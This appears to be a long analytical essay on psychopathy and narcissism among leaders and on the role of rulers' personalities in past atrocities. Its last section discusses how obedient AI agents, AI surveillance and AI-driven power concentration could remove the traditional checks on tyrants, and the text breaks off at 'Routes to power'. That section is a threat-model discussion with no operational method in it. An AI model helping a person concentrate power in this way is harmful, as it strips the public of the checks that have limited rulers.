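In June 2017, the journal *Crime Psychology Review* retracted a review article by Katarina Fritzon and Brooks, which had suggested that as many as one in five executives might show the hallmarks of psychopathy. The notice said little about why, but Fritzon told Retraction Watch (2018) that she had paraphrased a description of an existing theory of corporate psychopathy from another student's thesis, thinking it was Brooks's. The retraction doesn't settle whether the 21% figure is right, because the survey data weren't the reason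 for it and the chapter is a separate publication. Sanz-García and colleagues still cited the figure in their 2022 Spanish study, as a rate that some research had found in particular groups.

The figure also raises the pooled estimate. A rough calculation from the sample sizes suggests that the other two studies would average about 8%, and one of those sampled advertising staff. The only estimate for managers assessed with a strict test is Babiak's 3.9%, or 1.5% if the missing items count as zeros.

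### Becoming a leader is different from leading well

Psychologists who study leadership distinguish emergence (whether others see someone as a leader or choose them to lead) from effectiveness (how well the person then does the job). Dark traits relate differently to emergence than to effectiveness.

*Narcissism and Leadership* (Grijalva, Harms and colleagues, 2015) combined 18 samples, totaling 3,131 people, to examine whether narcissistic people are more likely to emerge as leaders. The average correlation between narcissism and emerging as a leader was .12, or .16 after a correction for imperfect measurement. Even the corrected correlation is small, since it means that differences in narcissism account for between 2% and 3% of the variation in who emerges as a leader.

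The correlation was .18 when raters had known the person for less than a week and .09 when they had known them longer. The intervals overlap, so the difference could be due to chance, but it fits an earlier study by Delroy Paulhus in which groups met repeatedly for several weeks. Members described the narcissists in their group as confident and entertaining after the first meeting, but as hostile and arrogant by the end.

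Narcissists seem to have this advantage because they are outgoing. Narcissism had a correlation of .55 with extraversion, and extraversion had a correlation of .33 with emergence. The product of these, .18, is slightly more than the whole correlation between narcissism and emergence. When Grijalva and her colleagues compared people who were equally extraverted, the narcissists were no more likely to become leaders. Groups apparently choose talkative, assertive people, and get more narcissists as a side effect. Knowing this is useful for changing how groups choose, but the leaders are just as narcissistic whatever the reason they were chosen.

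These studies are far removed from presidential politics. Twelve of the 18 samples were undergraduates, and many of the measures came from group discussions with no appointed leader. Among working adults, the corrected correlation was .12.

Across 32 samples with 5,593 people, Grijalva and her colleagues found an average corrected correlation of .03 between narcissism and leadership effectiveness, which is not distinguishable from zero. The correlation was .29 when leaders rated their own effectiveness, .12 when subordinates rated it, .04 when supervisors did, and .02 when peers did.

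Because powerful people rarely fill in questionnaires, some studies of effectiveness measured narcissism indirectly. They used measures such as how prominent a chief executive's photograph was in the annual report, or how much more the chief executive earned than the next-highest-paid executive. The average correlation between narcissism and effectiveness in these studies was zero.

A further analysis by Grijalva and her colleagues suggested that the relationship was curved, although it averaged zero. Leaders with moderate narcissism tended to do better than those with very little or a great deal. The extremely narcissistic leaders who matter most here would be among those who do worse.

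Landay, Harms and Credé (2019) did a similar analysis for psychopathy, with 92 independent samples. Their abstract reports that psychopathy had a weak positive correlation with becoming a leader, a weak negative one with being an effective leader, and a moderate negative one with "transformational" leadership, meaning the ability to inspire people to work for shared goals. Psychologists usually call a correlation of around .1 weak and one of around .3 moderate. The relationships were also slightly curved. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, two of the researchers suggested that a little of the boldness that comes with psychopathy may help a leader make hard decisions, while more of it brings recklessness and fear.

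Marcus Credé told Iowa State University (2018) that people with psychopathic tendencies were "somewhat more likely to become leaders", but that there was no evidence that executive suites were full of psychopaths. The results differed by sex. In men, psychopathic tendencies correlated weakly and positively with becoming a leader and with being rated an effective one. In women, they had almost no relationship with becoming a leader and correlated negatively with rated effectiveness. If this is right, companies are worse at keeping callous men out of leadership than at keeping callous women out.

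Newer work looks at how narcissistic leaders behave. *Narcissism and Destructive Leadership* (2025), a pair of meta-analyses from Virginia Tech, found a correlation of .44 between a leader's narcissism and destructive leadership, based on 24 samples with 5,498 people. That is nearly three times the corrected correlation between narcissism and becoming a leader. Some of the correlation may come from people who dislike their boss and rate the boss badly on everything. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that narcissistic leaders are harmless because they are about as effective as others, since a leader can meet every sales target and still make the staff miserable.

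### Politicians

Few studies use politicians' descriptions of themselves. *Who Are the "Dark" Politicians?* (Maier et al., 2022) surveyed candidates for German state parliaments. The candidates' scores on the dark factor were about 0.5 to 0.7 points higher than students' on a scale from 1 to 5. If the standard deviation among students is around half a point, which would be typical for such a questionnaire, the average candidate scored more than one standard deviation above the average student.

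That difference would be much larger than any in the research on managers, so other explanations are worth checking. Sex explains some of it, because men score higher on dark traits and most candidates are men. If 65% of the candidates and 35% of the students were men, and men scored 0.3 points higher on average, the different mix of men and women would add about 0.1 points, which leaves most of the gap unexplained. Age makes the gap more surprising, because dark traits tend to decline with age and candidates are mostly older than students.

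A more serious problem is that scores on a short test depend on which items it contains, and some items mean something different to a politician. For example, one of the narcissism scales in Grijalva and colleagues' analysis includes the statement "If I were in charge I could get this country moving again". A nurse who agrees with this may be grandiose, but a candidate for office makes much the same claim as part of campaigning. Items about wanting attention or status have the same weakness, but items about enjoying other people's pain don't. Comparing answers to single items would therefore be more informative than comparing averages.

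Candidates and students also had different reasons to take part and different audiences in mind. Politicians might understate their dark traits for fear of a leak, or the most ruthless might not reply at all. Either would mean that the true gap is larger than the measured one. A fair test would give the same questionnaire in the same year to candidates and to voters of the same age, sex and education. Until then, the German result gives some reason to suspect that candidates have somewhat darker personalities than other people, but it is not a good measure of the difference.

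It also covers candidates for office, most of whom lose, so it is better evidence about who wants power than about who gets it.

Researchers studying heads of government have mostly relied on expert ratings. *Fearless Dominance and the U.S. Presidency* (Lilienfeld et al., 2012) estimated psychopathic traits in the 42 American presidents up to George W. Bush. The estimates came from a long personality questionnaire that more than a hundred biographers and other specialists had filled in about the presidents they knew most about. The study divided the traits into fearless dominance, which is roughly boldness and social confidence, and impulsive antisociality, which is closer to what most people mean by psychopathy.

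Presidents high in fearless dominance did better in historians' rankings and in ratings of how well they persuaded the public and handled crises. Theodore Roosevelt scored highest on this trait. Impulsive antisociality had little relationship with overall performance, but was associated with some bad outcomes, such as tolerating unethical behaviour by subordinates. Fearless dominance is essentially boldness, which many psychologists would not consider part of psychopathy, so headlines claiming that psychopathic traits make good presidents are misleading.

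Watts and colleagues (2013), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Grandiose Narcissism*, applied the same approach to narcissism in the same 42 presidents. They estimated that presidents were more narcissistic than the general population, and later presidents more than earlier ones. Lyndon Johnson scored highest. The more grandiose presidents won more of the popular vote and were rated greater overall, but they also faced more impeachment resolutions and behaved unethically more often.

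The specialists were asked to describe each president as he was in the five years before he took office. This was a sensible precaution, but they already knew how his presidency had turned out. Someone who has spent years writing about a president's triumphs will probably remember the younger man as bold, and someone writing about a disgraced president will notice early signs of dishonesty. This bias could produce a link between boldness and greatness in the ratings even if the two were unrelated. The sample is also small. With 42 presidents, a correlation has to be about .3 to be statistically significant by the usual standard.

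*The Peculiar Personality of Strongmen* (Nai and Toros, 2020) compared experts' ratings of autocrats with their ratings of other political leaders from around the world. The experts rated the autocrats higher on narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism. We would expect this result whether or not ruthless people are more likely to become autocrats. An expert who knows that a ruler has jailed his opponents will rate him as more callous for it. An equally callous politician in a country with strong courts has fewer chances to show his callousness.

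Raters' own politics can also bias their ratings of living or recent leaders, because people generally see more malice in politicians they oppose. Averaging many experts' ratings removes individual quirks but not a bias that most of them share. Expert agreement about a politician is therefore stronger evidence of his reputation than of his personality. The ratings would be more convincing if they came from people who had worked closely with the leader before he was powerful, and if experts on the left and right gave similar answers.

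How far the personalities of particular dictators explain what their regimes did is a separate question with its own historical evidence.

### Does power attract such people, reward them or change them?

If leaders do have darker personalities, it may be because callous people want power more than others do, because they are better at getting it, or because power changes people who were fairly ordinary before. These explanations can all be true at once. Checking people's characters before they gain power can only help with the first two, because in the third the traits develop afterwards.

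*What is malevolence?* argues that malevolent people are plausibly both more motivated and better able to gain power, and that they may also keep it for longer. Others do often form slightly worse impressions of people with dark traits, but being liked slightly less is not much of an obstacle, and narcissists in particular can be charming at first. Many of Babiak's managers, for example, held senior posts even though their bosses had noticed their poor teamwork.

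The best evidence against a large advantage comes from *People with Disagreeable Personalities Do Not Have an Advantage in Pursuing Power at Work* (Anderson et al., 2020), which measured the personalities of two groups of students before they started their careers and their power at work about 14 years later. Being disagreeable, which here meant being selfish, aggressive and manipulative, made no difference to how much power they gained. Extraverts did gain more power, as Grijalva's results would suggest.

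The researchers also found out why disagreeable people had no advantage. Such people intimidated others more, which helped them, but they were less generous and did less for their colleagues, which held them back about as much. This suggests that the outcome depends on the setting. The two effects cancel out in an office where a manager needs colleagues' goodwill, but intimidation may help far more than generosity in a violent revolutionary party. The finding also leaves open whether someone who can intimidate rivals and fake generosity towards everyone else would do better than either a disagreeable or an agreeable person.

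The study measured personality years before any participants had power, so its measurements aren't affected by hindsight or by what power does to people. That makes it stronger evidence than any comparison between current leaders and everyone else. But its participants were students at good universities who went on to ordinary careers, and few if any will have become heads of state. It also measured disagreeableness across its normal range, which may not tell us much about the most callous 1%.

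Experiments can test whether power changes behaviour, because researchers can assign it at random. Bendahan and colleagues (2015), in *Leader Corruption Depends on Power and Testosterone*, made some participants leaders and let them decide how to divide real money between themselves and their followers. Leaders could choose options that paid them more but reduced the total for the group. In the first experiment, with 478 people, leaders took more at the group's expense when they had more followers or more options to choose from.

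The second experiment, with 240 people, followed the leaders' decisions over repeated rounds. Leaders who had scored high on a test of honesty took less at first, but those among them with a lot of power also became more corrupt over time. Corruption was worst among leaders who had both a lot of power and a high natural level of testosterone.

So power changed how randomly chosen people behaved, within about an hour and for small sums. It is less clear whether it changed their personalities. They may have been greedy from the start, and only learned that with power they could take the money without consequences. This distinction doesn't matter much to people living under a ruler, but it matters for prediction, because it means that a person's good behaviour without power is weak evidence of how they will behave with it.

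Other research suggests that power doesn't affect everyone in the same way. In *Does Power Corrupt or Enable?*, DeCelles and colleagues (2012) studied how feeling powerful affected selfishness, using a survey of working adults and a laboratory experiment. People became more selfish when they felt powerful if being moral was not an important part of their identity, and less selfish if it was. Power seemed to strengthen the tendencies they already had. This fits poorly with Bendahan's finding that honest leaders were corrupted as well, though the two studies measured different traits, and Bendahan's leaders had many rounds in which they could become corrupt.

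*Power Corrupts, but Control Does Not* (Cislak et al., 2018) distinguishes between power over other people and control over one's own life, which usually both come with a high position. In its three studies, people who felt they had more power over others were more aggressive and more willing to exploit people, while those who felt more in control of their own lives were less so. The two effects worked against each other among employees in high positions, which may explain why studies that only compare bosses with subordinates get mixed results.

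These were mainly correlations between questionnaire answers, so they can't show which came first. A person who enjoys exploiting others may seek out power over them, or may exaggerate how much of it they have. Taken with the experiments, though, they make it likely that power over others worsens behaviour somewhat on average. That is a problem even if people with dark traits are no more likely to gain power, since it would apply to whoever ends up in charge.

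Researchers can at most randomly assign people control over a few others' earnings for an afternoon, so no experiment comes close to testing the effects of decades of absolute rule.

### What a small advantage does at the top

A correlation of .1 between a dark trait and gaining power is nearly negligible among ordinary managers, but it matters more among the most powerful leaders.

Suppose that everyone has a "power score", which combines everything that helps a person gain power, including talent, ambition, family and luck. Leaders are the people with the highest scores. Suppose also that 1.2% of people count as psychopaths, as in the PCL-R studies. On a bell curve, this puts the cut-off for psychopathy 2.26 standard deviations above average. Finally, suppose that psychopathy and the power score have a correlation of .1 and follow a bivariate normal distribution, a two-dimensional version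 of the bell curve.

In a country with 80 million adults, about 80 people would be one-in-a-million leaders. Their power scores average 4.95 standard deviations above the mean. With a correlation of .1, their psychopathy scores average a tenth of that, or 0.495 standard deviations above the mean. This puts the psychopathy cut-off about 1.76 standard deviations above the average leader, and nearly 4% of the leaders are past it, more than three times the rate among all adults.

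With a correlation of .3, the average leader is 1.48 standard deviations above the mean in psychopathy, and about 21% of leaders are above the cut-off. The table also gives results for less exclusive groups.

| Correlation with gaining power | Top 1 in 100 | Top 1 in 10,000 | Top 1 in a million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −.1 | 0.6% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| 0 | 1.2% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| .1 | 2.3% | 3.1% | 3.8% |
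| .2 | 4.0% | 6.8% | 9.8% |
| .3 | 6.4% | 13% | 21% |

If Babiak's managers were the top 1% of the population, his 3.9% would fit a correlation of about .2, and 1.5% would fit a correlation of less than .1. The share of psychopaths among leaders also depends on their share of the general population. If that is 4.5%, as the pooled estimate from all tests suggests, a correlation of .1 would mean that about 11% of one-in-a-million leaders are psychopaths, and a correlation of .3 would mean that about 41% are.

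The sign of the correlation matters as much as its size, because if psychopathy makes it slightly harder to gain power, the same arithmetic makes psychopaths rarer at the top than anywhere else. The meta-analysis of psychopathy and leadership found a weak positive correlation, while Anderson and his colleagues found none for a closely related trait. The best guess for companies in rich countries is therefore a correlation between 0 and .1. A correlation of .3 would require a much harsher system than any psychologists have studied.

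The least secure assumption is that the relationship stays the same at the extremes. Psychopathy scores clearly don't follow a bell curve. In Babiak's sample, most people scored near zero and a few scored above 30. That alone would not invalidate the calculation, because one can convert any ranking of people into a bell curve. But the calculation does depend on psychopathy still being a slight advantage among people who are already extremely callous and competing for extremely powerful positions. The available correlations come mostly from students and employees in the middle of the range, and they may not hold at the extremes.

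The calculation may give too high a figure, for two reasons. The curved relationships in both meta-analyses suggest that very high levels of these traits are a handicap. People also reach the top in stages, over decades, which gives their colleagues time to find out what they are like. A trait that makes a good first impression but leads to bad appraisals may help someone win early promotions but make later ones less likely.

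The figure could also be too low. At the highest level all the contenders are likely to be able and ambitious, so a willingness to do things that the others won't may decide the contest. Some systems reward this willingness, as when a party leader rises by denouncing colleagues or having them killed. The correlation could be far above .3 in such a system, and data from American offices would be almost useless for estimating it. Measurement error also lowers correlations, which is why the figure for narcissism and emergence rose from .12 to .16 once Grijalva and her colleagues corrected for it.

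People also reach power by different routes. A monarch inherits it, a founder keeps control of a company by holding on to shares, and a general may seize a country in one night. Each route selects for different traits, and inheritance may hardly select for personality at all. The table is best used to see how much depends on the correlation for a particular route. Nobody has measured that correlation for the routes that lead to control of a state or of a leading AI company.

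## How much did leaders' personalities contribute to past atrocities?

Leaders' personalities probably made a large difference to some of the worst atrocities of the twentieth century, though nobody can say how large. The best evidence is that killing sometimes fell sharply when a ruler died and a successor took over the same party and police. But the rulers with the darkest traits were usually also fanatics with hardly any checks on their power, and there have been too few of them to separate these causes cleanly.

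### Hitler, Stalin and Mao

Althaus and Baumann start with the personal conduct of Stalin, Mao and Hitler. Stalin turned on old friends, gave detailed instructions on how to torture prisoners, and ordered their loved ones to watch. Mao took pleasure in watching torture. Hitler had the men who tried to kill him in 1944 hanged and the hangings filmed. His armaments minister, Albert Speer, said that Hitler "loved the film and had it shown over and over again".

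Personal cruelty of this kind is better evidence of character than a death toll, because it served no political purpose. A calculating ruler might kill his rivals to keep his position, but watching them die wouldn't help him keep it.

The historical record best supports the stories about Stalin. Soviet archives hold hundreds of lists that he signed, naming about 40,000 people, most of whom the secret police then shot. The claim that Mao enjoyed torture comes from a biography by Jung Chang and Jon Halliday, which many historians of China have criticised for using its sources selectively. Althaus and Baumann also rely on Frank Dikötter, who quotes Mao as saying in 1959, during the Great Leap Forward famine, that it would be better to let half the people die so that the other half could eat. Other historians who have studied the speech think he meant cutting industrial projects. Speer had served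 twenty years for war crimes and had good reason to make Hitler look uniquely depraved.

No psychologist assessed any of the three with a modern test, so any diagnosis relies on interpreting stories like these. Propaganda distorts the stories in both directions, since each regime portrayed its leader as the selfless father of the nation, while exiles and enemies had reasons to pass on the worst rumours. Diagnoses of the same man also differ. Althaus and Baumann's sources on Stalin's treatment of his friends include a book in which Hershman and Lieb attribute his tyranny to manic depression, which isn't a dark trait.

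A deeper problem is circularity, which also affects experts' ratings of autocrats. If we infer that Stalin was callous because he signed death lists, we can't then use his callousness to explain why he signed them.

Evidence from before the crimes avoids this problem. In January 1923 Lenin dictated a note calling Stalin too rude and urging the party to replace him as general secretary with someone more patient and considerate. The biographer Stephen Kotkin doubts that the note is Lenin's, but most historians accept it. If it is genuine, a close colleague saw something wrong with Stalin fourteen years before the Great Terror. But rudeness is a much milder fault than a willingness to commit mass murder, and Lenin had ordered many executions himself. Kotkin also argues that politics and dictatorship did much to form Stalin's character, which would fit the experiments in which power made people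 more selfish.

### What happened when a ruler died

The Soviet Union is a better comparison, because the party, its doctrine and its secret police all outlived Stalin. The police shot about 680,000 people in 1937 and 1938, by their own count. Stalin died on 5 March 1953, and within about a month his successors had announced the release of more than a million prisoners, dropped an invented case against a group of mostly Jewish doctors, and banned torture in interrogations. They shot the police chief, Lavrenti Beria, that December. But when Vyacheslav Molotov and other old Stalinists tried and failed to oust Nikita Khrushchev in 1957, Khrushchev made Molotov ambassador to Mongolia, whereas Stalin would very likely have had him killed.

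These successors had used violence themselves. Khrushchev had approved arrests and executions in the 1930s, and in 1956 he sent tanks to crush a revolt in Hungary, where about 2,500 Hungarians died. The comparison is more convincing because men who had taken part in Stalin's terror largely gave it up after he died. Mikhail Gorbachev later let Eastern Europe leave the Soviet bloc with little use of force. Althaus and Baumann list him among the autocrats who did comparatively well, along with Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore and Atatürk of Turkey. The list is only suggestive, because they chose it knowing how each man had ruled, and because Atatürk was president when the Turkish army killed thousands of Kurds in Dersim in 1937 and 1938.

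The Soviet contrast has weaknesses too. Lenin's police shot tens of thousands of people before Stalin was in charge, so mass killing was possible under another leader. The Great Terror ended in late 1938, while Stalin still ruled, so a constant personality can't by itself explain why the killing rose and fell. The historian Oleg Khlevniuk attributes the timing mainly to Stalin's fear of traitors at home in a coming war. Finally, Stalin's successors had a motive for restraint that he lacked, because each had spent years afraid of arrest and didn't want to live that way again.

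One case can't show whether things would have changed anyway. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, reduced this problem by studying many leaders' deaths. Leaders often lose office because the economy is doing badly, so comparing growth before and after an ordinary change of government confuses cause and effect. The timing of a fatal heart attack or plane crash, however, is more or less random. Among 1,108 leaders in 130 countries between 1945 and 2000, they found 57 who died in office from natural causes or accidents and whose countries' growth could be compared before and after the death. They excluded assassinations, which may have economic causes.

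They compared average growth in the five years before each death with the five years after it, skipping the year of the death. The variance of the change in growth was 31% higher around these deaths than at other times in the same country. If leaders didn't matter, it should have been no higher.

That figure gives a rough size for the effect. Annual growth in these countries had a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points, or a variance of 36. Chance alone therefore gives a five-year average a variance of 36/5 = 7.2, and the difference between two such averages a variance of 14.4. An extra 31% of 14.4 is about 4.5. If the old and new leaders are unrelated draws from the same pool, each contributes half of this, about 2.25, which is a standard deviation of 1.5. A leader one standard deviation better than average therefore adds about 1.5 percentage points to annual growth.

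The effect on growth came from autocracies. It was about 2.1 percentage points for the 29 autocrats, while the deaths of 22 democratic leaders made no detectable difference, though a modest effect could go undetected in a group that small. China's economy grew by 1.7% a year under Mao and 5.9% a year afterwards. Among autocrats, Jones and Olken found the strongest effect for the nine who ruled without political parties and none for the fifteen who ruled with them. This makes the study harder to apply to Hitler, Stalin and Mao, who all ruled through a party, although each had made his party obey him.

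Growth rates are only indirect evidence about atrocities. They reflect every difference between leaders, including competence and economic beliefs, and China's growth under Deng Xiaoping after Mao probably owes more to his views on markets than to his kindness. On average, growth neither rose nor fell after a leader died, so Jones and Olken's study shows that leaders differ but not which traits make them better or worse. They chose growth partly because it is a demanding test, since a whole economy is harder to change than a single policy. A massacre can begin with an order, so if an unconstrained ruler can change national growth, he can probably also change how many people his police shoot.

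But this is an inference, and their one direct test doesn't support it. They found no unusual changes in armed conflict after leaders died, though they warn that their sample may be too small to detect any. Their measure was also poorly suited to this purpose. It rates conflict from 0 to 3, and every conflict with more than 1,000 deaths a year scores 3, so it can't distinguish a small war from a catastrophe. It would also largely miss a government killing its own unarmed citizens. Their list of deaths omits all Soviet leaders, including Stalin.

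### Ideology and political systems

The essay *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* emphasises what the killers in past atrocities believed. It defines ideological fanaticism as absolute certainty, division of people into good and evil, and readiness to use any means. Its dataset covers 116 atrocities since 1800 with more than 100,000 deaths each and 266 million in total. The ten worst account for 68% of those deaths. The essay judges fanaticism to have been a major cause of eight of the ten. The exceptions are the First World War and King Leopold II's rule of the Congo.

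The essay also classifies the events with more than 500,000 deaths, which total 253 million deaths, by motive and regime type. Fanatical actors account for 69% of these deaths. Totalitarian regimes account for 60%, other authoritarian regimes for 30%, and democracies for less than 3%. This table, calculated from the essay's totals, shows that fanaticism and totalitarianism overlap heavily.

| Deaths in millions | Fanatical actors | All other actors | Total |
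| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Totalitarian regimes | 138 | 15 | 153 |
| All other regimes and groups | 36 | 64 | 100 |
| Total | 174 | 79 | 253 |

The essay attributes only 40 million of the 79 million deaths in the middle column to non-fanatical actors, so the other 39 million presumably occurred in cases in between.

Fanatics were responsible for about nine-tenths of the deaths under totalitarian regimes, so we can't tell from the death tolls whether the beliefs or the system contributed more. The essay argues that the beliefs came first. Hitler published his racial theories in *Mein Kampf* in 1925, eight years before he took power, and Lenin called for a "war of extermination" in 1906. This is good evidence that they held their ideas before they took office. But they presumably had their personalities by then too, so the timing doesn't show whether beliefs or personality mattered more.

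These percentages are shares of deaths, not risks. To learn how dangerous fanatical governments are, we would need to know how many governments of each kind there were, how long they lasted and how many people they ruled. Democracies were rare for much of the period, so their share would be small even if they were no safer than other governments. *Isolating the Roles of Religion, Ethnicity, and Political Ideology in Mass Atrocities* (Eswaran, 2021) statistically analyzes the same two centuries. In Eswaran's model, groups kill to gain territory, and a sense of "us" against "them" makes them more willing to do so. Religion, ethnicity and political ideology were all associated with atrocities, religion more strongly than ethnicity.

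The choice of events matters too. The dataset covers intentional killing and leaves out accidental famines. It includes the Ukrainian famine of the 1930s, on the grounds that Stalin deliberately made it worse, but excludes about 30 million deaths in Mao's Great Leap Forward and 25 to 30 million in famines in British India. The researchers didn't apply this rule entirely consistently. Because records were poor, they included deaths from hunger and disease in three nineteenth-century cases, including the Taiping Rebellion in China, where they think only about half the deaths came directly from violence.

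One reader objected that it is circular to select intentional killings and then find fanaticism behind them. An author replied that people also kill on purpose for strategic advantage or resources, and that including famines would change the picture little. Adding deaths from the Great Leap Forward and the Indian famines would bring the total to about 310 million. If the Great Leap Forward counts as fanatical and the Indian famines don't, the fanatical share falls only from 69% to 66%. The democratic share is much less robust. It rises from under 3% to about 11% if Victorian Britain counts as a democracy, which is debatable because most adults couldn't vote.

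The essay excludes unintended deaths on the grounds that intentional killing shows what people want for its own sake, which will matter more as technology reduces hunger and disease. This makes sense for studying fanatics, but less so for studying dark traits. A callous ruler who exports grain while peasants starve may not want them to die, but doesn't care enough to stop. Leaving out unintended deaths therefore removes some of the cases in which callousness could have mattered most.

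Other readers thought the essay was too easy on liberal states. In Indonesia in 1965 and 1966, the army and its allies killed between 500,000 and a million people in an anti-communist purge, which the United States encouraged and supported with intelligence. One reply was that fanatical anti-communism had driven the killings, and that the United States had betrayed its own principles by supporting them. As a reader pointed out, Marxists defend communism in the same way. Liberalism will always look better if the worst acts of liberal governments count as lapses from it while the worst acts of communist governments count as communism. A free press and independent courts do make such crimes harder to hide and easier to stop, but these are differences between institutions more than between ideals.

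A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argued that unequal power is a more basic cause of atrocities than ideology. On this view, the Mongols and the European colonisers killed on a huge scale because they could, and would have killed just as many people without their ideologies. The reply was that evenly matched sides fight more destructive wars, and that the years of American dominance after the Cold War were unusually peaceful. Both points may be right, because wars between equals and massacres of the helpless have different causes.

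The commenter made an exception for Stalin's purge, which seemed to them too useless and self-destructive to explain without ideology. But a ruler's suspicion and vindictiveness would explain it at least as well.

### The people who carried out the killing

Whatever the leaders were like, most of their followers were not psychopaths. Leader Maynard (2022), in *Ideology and Mass Killing*, reports that five decades of research have found that most perpetrators were ordinary people. Mass killing needs the help or acceptance of large parts of a society for months or years, and there are too few sadists to provide it. Secret police forces and armies sometimes try hard to keep psychopaths and sadists out. Only a small minority of killers seem to have killed to avoid being killed themselves.

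Leader Maynard also argues that killers don't need strange utopian goals. In his account, hardliners stretch ordinary security concerns until civilians look like dangerous criminals and killing them looks like a soldier's duty. Most wars and crises pass without mass killing, so he thinks it depends on whether people with such ideas are in charge as well as on circumstances.

This is strong evidence against blaming personality for the conduct of the many people who carry out a massacre, but much weaker evidence about the few who order one. As he says of coercion, somebody at the top has to decide that violence is the right course.

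Psychologists have rarely been able to examine leaders responsible for atrocities. At Nuremberg in 1945 and 1946, the psychiatrist Douglas Kelley and the psychologist Gustave Gilbert studied the same captured Nazi leaders and used the same inkblot test, but came to opposite conclusions. Gilbert thought Hermann Göring was a psychopath, while Kelley thought the defendants were much like ambitious men anywhere.

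The best modern evidence comes from Chile. *Psychopathy and crimes against humanity* (Hare, Rocuant-Salinas and colleagues, 2022) used the PCL-R to assess former soldiers and police imprisoned for crimes under the Pinochet dictatorship of 1973 to 1990. According to El Ciudadano's *New Study Reveals High Psychopathic Traits Among 101 Convicted Human Rights Violators*, the study covered 101 men, 84% of the inmates of their prison, and about two-thirds had been officers. Their average score was 21.06 out of 40, almost the same as the 20.93 for ordinary Chilean offenders. *The construct of psychopathy in a Chilean prison population* reports a similar average of 20.9 for 209 ordinary prisoners.

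The Pinochet-era prisoners and ordinary offenders had similar total scores but very different profiles. The prisoners scored low on impulsivity and antisocial history, but extremely high on manipulation, coldness and lack of guilt. One in ten had the maximum score on these interpersonal and emotional items, compared with one in 200 ordinary offenders. Althaus and Baumann fear this combination of traits most, and it appeared in men whose average total was nine points below the usual cut-off for psychopathy.

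The study doesn't show that callousness led these men to kill. They were assessed decades after the crimes, at an average age of 71, and people generally become less impulsive with age. Armies also tend to turn away recruits with criminal records, which would lower the scores for antisocial history. The assessors knew what the men had done, and a lack of remorse adds to the score. When an assessor asked about his victims, one prisoner replied, "What victim? I only killed communists." That could reflect a psychopath's indifference or a sincere belief that he had fought a just war. A better test would compare these men with officers who served the same regime at the same time but took no part in its crimes.

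The Chilean results are compatible with Leader Maynard's. An organisation that rejects uncontrollable sadists may still accept and even promote callous people who follow orders and plan well. Men convicted of kidnapping and murder are also a small and unusual group compared with everyone who helps a regime kill.

### Can personality, ideology and institutions be told apart?

The question of what percentage of an atrocity was due to the leader's personality may have no answer. Suppose that a massacre happens only if the ruler is callous and nobody can stop him. Either a kinder ruler or an independent parliament would have prevented every death, so each cause is responsible for 100% of the deaths, and the percentages add up to 200%.

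The causes of atrocities also produce one another. Althaus and Baumann cite studies that link dark traits to support for political violence. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* suggests that narcissism leads some people to invent or adapt fanatical ideologies, which then bring them devoted followers who can't see what their leader is like. A leader with enough followers can remove the institutions that limit him. By the time the killing starts, the leader's personality, the ideology and the political system all favor it, partly because he has shaped the ideology and the system himself.

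North and South Korea show how hard it is to separate the effects of a leader, his ideology and his political system. The two countries shared a language and culture until the mid-twentieth century, and South Koreans are now more than 20 times richer than North Koreans and far freer. That rules out Korean culture as the explanation. But Kim Il-sung, his ideology and a totalitarian state all came to the North at about the same time, so we can't tell from the comparison which of them did the most damage.

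Institutions, ideology and personality seem to affect different things. Institutions largely determine how much a leader's personality matters, as Jones and Olken's results for autocrats and democrats suggest. Ideology has more influence on who the victims are and why so many people agree to help. Personality probably matters most for how far the killing goes and whether it stops once it has served its purpose. Stalin differed most from his successors in these two respects.

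A ruler's wishes can also spread without orders. The historian Ian Kershaw has described how Nazi officials competed to guess what Hitler wanted and then did it unasked, often going further than anyone had told them to. Hitler's hatred could shape the work of people he never met. But none of these dictators personally killed many people, and each relied on a very large number of soldiers, police officers and clerks who were willing to do it for him.

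## How could advanced AI enlarge the harm one malevolent person can do?

Until now, every tyrant has had to persuade or frighten large numbers of people into working for him. If advanced AI did those people's work, one callous or cruel person could do far more harm, and for longer. The size of the increase depends on how capable and obedient AI becomes, and on whether a small group can keep the best systems to itself. Heads of government seem better placed to do this than company leaders or criminals.

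### What has limited tyrants so far

Soldiers can refuse orders. The plotters who tried to remove Gorbachev in August 1991 included the defence minister and the head of the KGB, but the special forces they were counting on wouldn't storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. Political scientists such as Naunihal Singh treat coups as coordination problems. Officers want to be on the winning side and fear being shot for treason if the coup fails, so each decides whether to join based on what he expects the others to do. Plotters therefore have to convince everyone that they have already won. *Extreme power concentration: a map and research directions*, a 2026 overview of the field, points out that loyal AI agents would avoid this problem, because they would obey regardless of what the others did.

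Rulers already in office have a related problem. They need an army strong enough to crush a revolt, but that army is also strong enough to remove them. Many rulers split their forces so that, for instance, a presidential guard can fight the regular army. AI soldiers with no ambitions of their own might remove this danger, but they would create another. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), which applies research on coups to AI, notes that the ruler would then depend on the AI agents and the companies that provide them. The engineers behind the AI might then be able to overthrow him.

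Mass surveillance also takes many people. In 1989 East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 employees and 189,000 informers, together about one for every 60 inhabitants. AI can listen to calls and read messages without informers, and *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) says this dramatically reduces the cost and labour of mass surveillance.

Ordinary workers have had some power over rulers too. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states have served human interests reliably only because they needed people's participation. A government that wants taxes and recruits has a selfish reason to keep its citizens healthy and educated. If machines did nearly all the work and the fighting, that reason would disappear, and a general strike would do the ruler almost no harm. Some oil states already get most of their revenue without taxing their citizens,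 and many of them have poor political records.

Foreign rivals and death have stopped tyrants who faced no effective opposition at home. A foreign army ended Hitler's rule, and mass terror in the Soviet Union largely ended with Stalin's death. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (Stead and Hobbs, 2026) suggests that a self-reinforcing lead in AI could put a ruler beyond any foreign challenge. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* says that a government run by AI systems might preserve a dictator's values after he died.

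AI would probably weaken these limits at different times. Surveillance needs only software that can interpret text and speech, which already exists. Replacing soldiers would require reliable military robots, and replacing workers would require machines that could run almost the whole economy. Keeping a ruler's goals in force after his death is the hardest, since each generation of AI would have to pass them on to the next unchanged, and nobody knows whether that is possible. So a dictator may be able to detect every conspiracy long before he can manage without his army.

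### Routes to power

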